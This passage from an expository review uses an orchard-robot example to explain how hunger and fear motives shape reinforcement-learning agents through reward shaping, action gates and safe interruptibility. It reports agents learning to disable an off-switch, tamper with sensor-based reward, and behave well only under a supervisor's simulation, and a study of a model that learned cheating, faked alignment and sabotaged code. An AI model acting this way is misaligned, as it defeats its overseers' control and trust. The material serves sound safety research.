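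McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside Llama-3.3-70B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 26 features that differed between answers matched to their questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Removing these features cut the rate of starting over by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce the recovery rate. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced recovery by 30–45%, so the effect was not specific to the questions used to find them. But about half of the features were more active in on-topic text, so they do not form a simple detector for going off topic.

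Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text, and noticing the error does not require detecting the vector. When the researchers gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

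It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the increase from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from some internal resistance to the vector.

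A robot could recover in a similar way. If a false hunger signal pushed it towards the charger, it might turn back when it saw that its battery was full. A swap test that recorded only its first action would miss this recovery.

This recovery differs from offsetting through training because it happens anew in each answer and doesn't change the weights. McKenzie and colleagues tried to train a smaller model to recover in this way by fine-tuning it on examples of self-correction. The model started over more often but was no more likely to improve when it did. However, steering was off during the fine-tuning, so there was no vector for the model to learn to cancel.

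## A motive that shapes the reward

A hunger term in the reward acts only during training, so it can affect the finished robot only through the trained weights.

### How a reward term changes the weights

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

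The "max" term is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, s′. Suppose the designer rewards the orchard robot for falls in hunger, all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the robot plugs in, its hunger falls by 0.5, so the estimate for plugging in rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The next time it drives from the trees to the charger, the drive doesn't reduce its hunger, but the estimate for driving there still rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.11 because the robot can plug in when it arrives. After enough trips, the robot heads for the charger because that action has the highest stored estimate. If an engineer deletes the reward formula and stops the updates, the estimates don't change, so the robot behaves as before.

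Many algorithms adjust a policy network directly instead. A common rule is

change in weights = α × (return − expected return) × ∇ log π(a | o)

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. Hunger affects only the bracket. The update makes charging more likely in similar situations if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The finished policy π(o) contains neither the bracket nor the hunger formula.

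Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained such a network to control a simulated four-legged animal that needs two nutrients, from red and blue food. The reward was 100 times the fall in the animal's squared distance from its ideal nutrient levels, minus small penalties for tilting and effort. They then tested the animals with the network's weights fixed. Changing how much each nutrient counted in the animal's motivation changed its long-term feeding pattern. The reward does not affect the choice of actions during testing, so the difference must have come from the weights.

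The animal's network also received the two nutrient levels as inputs, along with 27 readings of its own body and 40 readings of the distances to food. Deleting the reward formula after training would not change how the animal feeds, but deleting the two nutrient inputs probably would. An engineer who wants to remove hunger from such an agent therefore has to specify whether she means the reward formula or the inputs.

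### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Shaping* means adding rewards to guide an agent's learning. It can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but it can also go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

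Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can keep gaining by repeating this loop forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step away from the goal, each loop gives a total reward of −2.

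Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that is best with this term is also best without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

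Only the potential of the starting situation remains, which the agent can't change. The term therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If γ is 1, the final potential isn't discounted toward 0, so the theorem also requires every policy to reach a final state with potential 0.

Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment has more freedom to change the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

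For the orchard robot, setting Φ = −λh gives

r = apples + λ[h(t) − γh(t+1)]

The code rewards the robot for reducing its hunger, but the best policy is the same as if it rewarded only apples, however large λ is. If a flat battery doesn't reduce the harvest, that policy never visits the charger.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that the hunger term can be replaced by a change in the learner's initial estimates. It compares a Q-learner that receives the shaping term with one that doesn't but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) for every action in situation s. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates.

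Suppose a step has r = 1, γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s′) = 5. The first learner's estimates start at 0 and its shaping term is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its error is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The second learner's estimates start at 2 and 5, so its error is also 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5. The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Any rule that depends only on differences between actions' estimates, including the exp(Q/τ) rule, therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities.

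Potential-based hunger works like a first guess about which situations are good, and later experience corrects it. The first guess can still matter if training stops early. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must have the same sequence of experiences. With a table of estimates, two learners that choose alike and meet the same chance events will keep having the same experiences, so this requirement is less restrictive than it sounds. Neural networks are a bigger problem for the equivalence, because weights that initially produce Φ differ from ordinary starting weights, and later updates change them differently.

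Even the boost to learning is unreliable. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the seemingly ideal case in which Φ equals the true value of each situation. The best action then earns a shaped reward of 0, and every other action earns less. If all the agent's estimates start at 0, the best action's estimate stays at 0 after the agent tries it. It is then tied with the untried actions, so the agent keeps trying those. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the best action's estimate rises above the others the first time the agent tries it.

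### Rewarding a fall in hunger

The most common motive reward in the homeostatic literature is nearly potential-based. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive D as the distance between its internal state and an ideal set point. The reward for a step is the amount by which drive falls:

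r = D(t) − D(t+1)

For the orchard robot, with a full battery as the set point, D is h. Setting Φ = −D in the formula of Ng and colleagues gives D(t) − γD(t+1). The two rewards are identical when γ = 1.

In that case, the rewards over T steps add up to D(0) − D(T), so what happened in between makes no difference. A robot that drains its battery completely and then refills it gets the same total reward as one that never lets the level drop. If every policy ends with a full battery, rewarding reductions in hunger doesn't affect which policy is best.

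When γ is below 1, the terms no longer cancel completely. Writing out the discounted sum gives

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … − D(1) − γD(2) − γ²D(3) − …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a slightly larger minus sign. What remains is

D(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D(t+1)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since the robot can't change D(0), it earns more by keeping its later drives low. Keramati and Gutkin use this to prove that maximising the discounted reward is the same as minimising the discounted deviations from the set point. Their proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the formula also holds for an endless run with bounded drives.

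Their theory predicts that an animal offered two outcomes that cancel each other out will first take the one that reduces its drive. Suppose a robot's hunger is 0.5, and it can either recharge now and drain the battery later, or do the reverse. With γ = 0.99, going from 0.5 to 0 and back earns 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005. Going from 0.5 to 1 and back earns −0.005. The first order is better by only 0.01, although the robot's hunger at the halfway point differs by 1 between the two orders.

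Splitting the reward in two explains why the difference is so small:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The only lasting influence comes from the other term, a penalty on the hunger level with weight 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, rewarding reductions in hunger at full weight produces the same best policy as penalising the hunger level at one hundredth of that weight.

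The factor 1 − γ matters little for an agent with no other reward, because multiplying all of its reward by a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence concerns an agent of this kind. The review by Yoshida and colleagues notes that the equivalence depends on discounting, and that later work has connected the drive-reduction reward to shaping. Most robots also have a job to do, and for them the factor can determine whether hunger affects behaviour at all.

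### When work outweighs hunger

Suppose a backup supply lets the orchard robot work with a flat battery. Its hunger stays at 1 until it recharges, which is this robot's way of eating, and then stays at 0. Recharging takes five steps, and on each of them the robot gives up 1 unit of work reward. With γ = 0.99, the cost is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 4.90

Hunger falls from 1 to 0 at the end of the fifth step, so the robot gains 0.99⁴ = 0.96 but gives up 4.90. The best policy is therefore never to eat. Waiting doesn't help, because it shrinks the loss and the gain by the same factor.

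If the designer multiplies the hunger term by 10, the gain becomes 9.61 and the best policy is to recharge at once. The threshold is a weight of about 5.1. A penalty on the hunger level after each step gives a very different result, because the robot then keeps paying for as long as it stays hungry:

| Hunger term in the reward | Gain from recharging | Cost in work | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
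| Fall in hunger, weight 1 | 0.96 | 4.90 | Never recharge |
| Fall in hunger, weight 10 | 9.61 | 4.90 | Recharge at once |
| Level of hunger, weight 1 | 96.06 | 4.90 | Recharge at once |

In the robot that never recharges, work has outweighed hunger, which is not a bypass. A larger network or longer training would only make the robot more certain to keep working. The designer has to change the weight or the form of the term and train again. (A motive can also alter γ itself, as fear did in von Haugwitz's agent.)

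The backup supply makes this example unusually harsh. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* assumes that homeostatic agents have a "vulnerable" body, meaning that a poor internal state makes it harder for them to look after themselves. A robot that slows down as its battery drains has a reason to recharge even if apples are its only reward. But its visits to the charger aren't evidence that the hunger term had any effect, because a robot trained without the term would make them too.

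Another reward can also shift the level that a robot maintains. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T for tasty food, regardless of need:

r = D(t) − D(t+1) + T

If drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion raises the internal state by K, a bonus of T per portion has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). Suppose a robot's set point is a charge of 0.8, each charging step adds 0.1, and the designer gives a bonus of 0.02 per step to encourage early learning. The robot then behaves as if its set point were 0.9. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that started well below the set point settled at it when given ordinary food and above it when given tasty food. The set point written in the code can therefore be a poor guide to the level the agent learns to keep.

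### When the network cannot see hunger

A designer can include hunger in the reward without giving the network any information about it. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of starting each shift hungry. Recharging gives a reward of 1 if the robot is hungry and 0 if it isn't, minus 0.3 for lost work in both cases. A network that receives a hunger signal learns to recharge only when the robot is hungry, for an average reward of 0.35 per shift. A network with no information about the battery has to follow the same rule on every shift. Always recharging gives an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and never recharging gives 0, so the network learns to recharge even when the battery is full. The agents that passed food to a partner whose need they couldn't observe had learned a similarly indiscriminate habit.

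If recharging instead subtracts 0.6 from the reward, the network without hunger information does best by never recharging. A network with that information would still recharge when hungry and would average a reward of 0.2. The robot that never recharges behaves exactly like one trained without the hunger term, so training has absorbed nothing from the term, even though it contributed to every reward.

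Most robots will have some indirect sign of their battery level. If the headlights dim when charge is low, a network trained on this reward may learn to recharge when the camera image gets darker. This works until an engineer fits headlights that stay bright. The network learned the habit because of hunger, but dim light triggers it, and the reward can't correct it after training has ended.

The theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can observe its internal state accurately. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) state in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* that their agent has access to the distance between each internal variable and its set point. Keramati and Gutkin also use a fully observable model, and they suggest studying noisy internal readings next. Candia-Rivera proposes that an agent's estimates of its internal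 state should serve as both its main reward and a control parameter, which would give those estimates a second way to affect behaviour.

When hunger is hidden from the network, the potential-based terms still sum to −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But a learner whose estimates can't vary with hunger can't store hunger-dependent starting values, so Wiewiora's substitution no longer works. He suggests that shaping may still benefit agents with a restricted view of their situation, but leaves the analysis to future work.

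### Changing the reading instead of the battery

If the robot's reward depends on its hunger, the robot has a reason to change its hunger, even if it has no reason to consult the hunger signal. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. It concerns variables that the agent can use to raise its reward, whereas the response incentives discussed earlier concern variables that influence the agent's decision.

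An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every best policy, the expected reward would change if X had the value it would have had under some other decision, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. For example, suppose the robot's best decision is to recharge. If the energy reading were instead what it would have been after more picking, the robot would lose the hunger part of its reward, so it has a control incentive on the reading.

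A graph allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Both halves of the path are necessary. Sunny weather might help the robot pick apples, but the robot can't affect the weather. Charging may always warm the battery, but if temperature has no effect on reward, the warming is only a side effect. As with response incentives, the graph can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

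For a robot with hunger in its reward, the path is

action → battery → energy reading → hunger → reward

The designer wants the robot to raise the reading by charging the battery. But if the robot can also affect the reading directly, it can raise the reading without charging the battery.

Suppose knocking the sensor against a post takes one step and leaves the reading stuck at "full". With the figures from the previous example, the robot gives up 1 unit of work to do this and removes all of its measured hunger. At a hunger weight of 2, the knock earns a net 2 − 1 = 1, while recharging loses about 3. At a weight of 10, the knock earns 9 and recharging earns 4.7. At weights between 1 and 5.1, the best policy is to break the sensor and never recharge, whereas without the post the robot would keep working. Raising the weight fixed the outweighed motive, but no weight fixes this problem, because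 the knock always earns more than recharging.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function's inputs, as here, from tampering with the function itself. An agent that could rewrite its own code might tamper with the function by setting λ to 0 or replacing the formula with a large constant. They mention a real case in which rats could press a button to stimulate a pleasure centre in their brains, and became so absorbed that they forgot to eat and sleep. They also cite versions of a Super Mario game in which a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code.

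Knocking a sensor requires much less skill than rewriting code. If the robot hits the post by accident a few times during training, ordinary updates will make it do so more often. Training has then absorbed an effect of hunger that the designer didn't want. The hunger log would show almost no hunger, and inspecting the code would not reveal the problem, because the formula h = 1 − e still works correctly.

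One remedy is to stop the reward from depending on the vulnerable reading. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it a reason to make users' opinions more predictable. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original preferences, changing their opinions no longer increases its reward. For the orchard robot, the designer could calculate hunger from a meter inside the charger, out of the robot's reach. The calculation would also need a record of the energy used. A robot that gains reward for energy received but loses none for energy spent could increase its reward by draining its battery and refilling it, much like the cyclist riding in circles.

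### What training absorbs beyond the rewarded cases

A reward term applies to the situations in training, but the habits it produces can appear in other situations. Keramati and Gutkin describe an example in animals. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and experimenters injected animals with it every day after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

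Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the pattern with a simulated agent whose only reward was a fall in drive. When the cue appears, the agent's temperature is normal and its drive is 0. Its response comes from what it has learned about the cue, and without the ethanol that response pushes its temperature away from the set point. The animals lost the habit after several more sessions without ethanol because they were still learning, whereas a network with fixed weights would keep it.

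Researchers studying deep reinforcement learning call a related failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In a 2022 paper, Langosco, Koch and co-authors trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, though it kept its skill at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, so the reward formula didn't determine which of the two the network would learn.

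In another of their experiments, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Similarly, a robot trained where chargers are rare could come to treat every charger as worth a stop, and spend its day recharging in an orchard that has one on every row.

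These agents carried a habit into a slightly different version of the same task. More recent work on language models has found that rewarded behaviour can spread much further. In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and co-authors at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and try to sabotage research code, none of which the training had rewarded. The researchers chose tasks they knew were open to cheating, so the experiment shows that such spread is possible but not how common it is.

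The same study found that when instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Two models can therefore earn reward for the same actions and learn different lessons. This remedy is a form of inoculation prompting, so the problem that *Conditional misalignment* found with that method is a reason for caution here too. The model in that case, however, learned by copying examples instead of from reward.

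It isn't clear how much of this applies to a robot with a hunger term. Language models have learned from human writing that cheating goes together with other kinds of misconduct, but a small network trained only in an orchard has no such associations. The coin and the keys are closer precedents for that robot, and the more likely failures are a habit tied to the wrong cue or one that continues after it has stopped being useful.

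## A motive that gates actions outside the network

Training cannot disconnect an action gate, because the gate's code runs after the network produces its output. For example, that code might send the orchard robot to its charger whenever hunger exceeds 0.8, regardless of what the network proposes. Training can still weaken the gate's effect by changing what the network proposes or by keeping the robot out of situations where the gate acts. Whether it does so depends on the kind of gate and on how the learning algorithm treats actions that the gate has changed.

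### Four kinds of gate

A gate that *blocks* forbids some actions and lets the network choose among the rest. Suppose the network gives picking a probability of 50%, searching 30%, and charging and waiting 10% each. If the gate blocks picking, the usual method is to scale up the remaining probabilities, so the robot searches 60% of the time, charges 20% and waits 20%.

A gate can *replace* the network's action with one of its own. In Hu and colleagues' self-driving car, an expert or a fallback controller takes over when fear passes a threshold.

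A gate that *reweights* makes some actions more or less likely, or adds a correction to a continuous action such as speed. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses both replacement and correction, though without a motive variable. A language model writes simple control rules for an agent that is still learning. In small games such as Blackjack, the rules replace the agent's actions for a while. In a simulated walking task, they add a correction to its joint commands. Matsuda's fearful agents also weighed fear against other considerations, but they learned their fear values, so fixed code did not do the weighting.

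A gate that *switches* changes which behaviour controls the agent, often for many steps. In Hasson's navigating robot, frustration caused a switch from one target to another.

When a gate hands control to another controller for a long time, the network can still be affected after it regains control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated drone that steers towards a destination through moving traffic. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. While another controller steers, that memory keeps updating from a flight path the network did not choose. After the network regained control, the risk of collision was higher than without the interruption, and its memory held less readable information about the task. Conrad and colleagues then gave the memory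 information about the interruption. Their best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with the standard recurrent network.

The orchard robot could have the same trouble. If hunger sends it to the charger for half an hour, it may misremember which trees it has searched when it returns. An engineer who saw it wandering afterwards might look for a fault in the hunger code and find none.

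### Offsetting a gate, or working around it

Suppose the network scores "advance" at 1 and "retreat" at 0, and the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The chance of advancing is

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

Fear adds 2 to the score of "retreat", which lowers the chance of advancing to

e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

If the network can recognise the situation, from a fear input or from the camera image, it can score advancing at 3 instead of 1. The chance of advancing then returns to 0.73, even though the gate still works as written.

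Training pushes the network to do this only where advancing earns more reward than retreating. In those cases, ordinary reward keeps pushing past 0.73. Once the network scores "advance" at 10, the robot advances more than 99.9% of the time despite the fear. A fixed addition to a score may therefore delay a behaviour without preventing it.

Limits on a network's output can prevent it from fully offsetting the gate. The drone in the study by Conrad and colleagues accepts turn commands between −1 and 1. If a gate subtracted 0.5 from each command, a network with the same output range could still produce any executed turn up to 0.5, but none above it. A designer who wants a correction to survive training should therefore cap the network's output before the gate acts on it.

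Adding 2 to the score for "retreat" multiplies its odds by about 7.4, but the network can cancel this by lowering its own score for that action. If "advance" is blocked, the robot can't choose it, whatever score the network gives it. The network may still find a substitute. For example, if fear blocks the command "forward" near the ditch, the robot can turn round and reverse along the edge. The designer could prevent this by blocking any command that would bring the robot too close to the ditch.

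If a replacing gate depends only on hunger, the network cannot substitute another action while the gate is active, because its proposal has no effect. The network can still influence when the gate activates. For example, a robot that recharges its battery at a hunger of 0.79 never activates a gate with a threshold of 0.8.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put all these gates into one framework. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards and a discount factor. It assumes that the agent executes the action its policy selects. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

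P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a gate, this equals π(a | s). In the fear example, π gives advancing a probability of 0.73 and P_A gives it 0.27. Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting distribution of executed actions the *empirical policy*.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action it proposes. For example, a supervisor could examine a network's activations and let the robot move only if they look safe. P_A can also describe a worn motor or random exploration, so a motive gate is one special case of it.

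The state must include everything the gate uses, including any frustration variable that builds up over time. Conrad and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting P_A depend on the history of observations and actions.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learned policy can adapt to a gate that lowers its reward:

- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, the policy changes its output to reduce the gate's effect at the current step. Raising the score for advancing is an example, and so is proposing a substitute action that the gate allows.
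- With an *adversarial state incentive*, the policy steers towards states where the gate interferes less. Leaving the apples beside the ditch on the trees is an example, and so is disabling an off switch.

Both are response incentives, the concept introduced earlier for observations, but here the whole policy responds to the gate's rule. An algorithm can produce this response without observing the rule, because the gate affects the experience the policy learns from.

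### How four algorithms treat the gate

Q-learning's update uses the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, while Sarsa's uses the estimated value of the action that comes next. With a gate, "the action that comes next" is ambiguous, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the policy, whether or not the gate would let it through. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent executes. Their fourth algorithm, UH-CMA-ES, is an evolution strategy. It has no action values and tries variations of the policy, favouring those that earn more total reward.

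An orchard with a fork in the road shows how these rules lead to different behaviour. The long way round always yields 6 apples. The other road runs beside the ditch, where the robot can drive on at full speed for 10 apples, drive slowly for 8, or turn back for none. A fear gate changes "drive on" to "turn back" nine times out of ten and lets the tenth attempt through. Apart from occasional exploration, the algorithms settle on these policies:

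| Algorithm | Choice at the fork | Proposal at the ditch | Apples per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Ditch road | Drive on | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Long way | Drive on | 6 |
| Evolution strategy | Ditch road | Drive slowly | 8 |

When the gate turns the robot back, Q-learning records the result under "turn back", because that is what the robot did. Its estimate for "drive on" is 10, based only on the attempts that got through. At the fork, it values the ditch road at 10, as if the robot were always free to take the best action there. The robot keeps choosing that road, and the gate keeps turning it back. Virtual Sarsa makes the same mistake, because the action it draws from the policy is also "drive on".

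Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot executes at the ditch, so it values the ditch road at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and takes the long way. It would still propose "drive on" at the ditch, because it accounts for the gate at future steps but not at the current one. It has what Langlois and Everitt call a state incentive but no policy incentive. The evolution strategy can have both incentives, since it compares only the totals, and driving slowly gives the highest one.

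Langlois and Everitt found the same three-way split in a test where a supervisor simulates the policy before letting it act. In that test, the evolution strategy learned to behave well only in the simulation.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best without the gate. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each action in each situation, and it requires the agent to keep executing every action in every situation. A gate that always blocks "drive on" violates this condition, so the estimate for that action never changes. If it starts at 0, Q-learning settles on driving slowly and looks as though it had adapted. If it starts at 20, the robot proposes "drive on" forever.

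Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge to. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, the gate turns on only when the policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best while the gate is off, but another looks better once the gate is on.

The result for Q-learning also depends on whether the training code records the proposed action or the executed one, so two teams using the same gate and algorithm could get opposite results. If the code records the proposed action, nine in ten of the results stored under "drive on" are failures, and the estimate falls to 1. Q-learning then learns to drive slowly, like the evolution strategy.

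### Safe interruptibility

Research on this problem began with a different sort of gate, an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to keep a learning agent from learning either to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Under their definition, as restated in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns while people sometimes interrupt it would eventually be optimal in a world with no further interruptions.

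The Q-learning robot at the fork meets the definition. It earns 10 apples a trip as soon as the designer removes the fear gate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. In their framework, the agent obeys an interruption only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. The agent can therefore keep trying the actions it needs to learn about, which is also why the orchard gate lets one attempt in ten through.

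*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the problem into a small test called Off-Switch. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives path lengths of 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the detour to press the button. The direct route scores 42 points if nothing interrupts the agent, and the detour scores 38. Under Leike and colleagues' limit of 100 steps, an interrupted episode scores −100. An agent that leaves the button alone averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29, so pressing it raises the average by 67 points per episode. Leike and colleagues still want the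 agent to leave the button alone, and they score its safety only on the episodes without an interruption.

In the Whisky-Gold test, the agent should take the gate into account. A flask of whisky worth 5 points lies on the way to gold worth 50. If the agent drinks the whisky, 90% of its later actions are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold, so it should walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained their four algorithms on both tests. They shrank the Whisky-Gold grid to four cells by two and, because random wandering costs little in so small a space, biased the random actions away from the gold. They also treated drunkenness as a gate on the policy's actions, where Leike and colleagues had changed the agent's own exploration rate. The table gives each trained policy's more likely move at the first point of decision:

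| Algorithms | Move in Off-Switch | Move in Whisky-Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Away from the button | Towards the whisky |
| Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy | Towards the button | Away from the whisky |

For each algorithm, all training runs ended with the same policy. In Off-Switch, individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during training, so the algorithm was less steady than it appears in the table. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to the fixed learning rate they used there.

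Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. *On-policy* algorithms learn the value of the policy they are following, while *off-policy* algorithms can learn about another policy, such as the best one. On their account, an off-policy algorithm ignores gates because it doesn't matter how the agent came to take an action. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores the gate. Whether an algorithm ignores the gate depends instead on which next action its update uses.

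### The trade-off between the two tests

None of the four algorithms passes both tests. Each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, and the reward does not specify which changes the designer wants it to accept. An agent that learns to avoid whisky because whisky spoils its later actions will, by the same process, learn to press a button that stops people from interrupting it.

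The designer can loosen this trade-off by choosing what to record. As Langlois and Everitt point out, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would avoid the whisky if the training code stored the action as it was before drunkenness changed it. Drunkenness would then be part of the environment, like a slippery floor. This works only if the change depends on nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state.

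The orchard robot could combine the two methods. Suppose a fear gate can change the network's command, and a worn motor then distorts the command it receives. If the code records the command between the gate and the motor, Q-learning ignores the gate but learns to compensate for the motor. If both effects happen inside one sealed component, the designer cannot separate them this way.

It isn't obvious that the designer of a motive gate should want the robot to ignore it. A robot that ignores its fear gate keeps getting blocked and earns 1 apple instead of 6 or 8. But fear still affects every trip, so setting it to zero in the trained robot would visibly change the robot's behavior. In the robot that takes the long way, training has absorbed the gate's effect, so the robot would stay away from the ditch even if an engineer deleted the gate. A fault in its fear code could go unnoticed for months.

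Good scores in Off-Switch can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of these tests to language models without training them on the tasks. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had a hidden safety score of 41.27, close to the 42 points for the direct route, and a visible reward of −1.64. With their limit of 50 steps, an agent that never pressed the button would average a visible reward of about (42 − 50) / 2 = −4, so both scores fit a model that walked through the interruption cell. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the cell for an object to collect and, when the interruption stopped it, concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that understood the cell might have behaved differently.

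### Where policy-gradient methods fit

Many current agents learn by policy gradient, the method described earlier that adjusts the policy network directly. How they respond to a gate depends on how the training code handles the steps where the gate acts.

If the code credits the return to the proposed action, the gate is part of the environment. At the ditch, proposing "drive on" earns 1 apple on average and proposing "drive slowly" earns 8, so training favours driving slowly. This resembles the evolution strategy if the gate responds only to the proposed action and the situation.

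The code may instead treat the agent and the gate as one combined policy. Ma and colleagues worked out what happens then. If the gate acts with probability g(s) in situation s, the update for an executed action a carries the weight

(1 − g(s)) × π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)

where π̃ is the combined policy. When the gate is certain to act, g(s) = 1 and the weight is zero, so the network learns nothing from that step. Ma and colleagues note that the network can remain unreliable in situations that often trigger the gate. A common remedy is an extra loss that trains it to imitate the gate's actions, which deliberately writes the gate's effect into the weights.

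Training still uses the steps before the gate acts, however. The return from choosing the ditch road includes what happened after the gate turned the robot back, so training makes that choice less likely. The network learns to avoid triggering the gate without learning what to do when the gate acts, much like empirical Sarsa.

Soft actor-critic, a method often used for continuous control, trains a policy network against learned action values and can reuse old experience. Ma and colleagues build on it because it can learn from steps at which their guidance changed the action. Their convergence proof calculates the value of the next situation by averaging over the actions the guided agent would execute, as in empirical Sarsa, but the training loss they give for the implementation averages over the actions the network would choose, as in virtual Sarsa. The difference matters little in their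 experiments, where the guidance ends partway through training, but the two rules could lead to different behaviour under a permanent fear gate.

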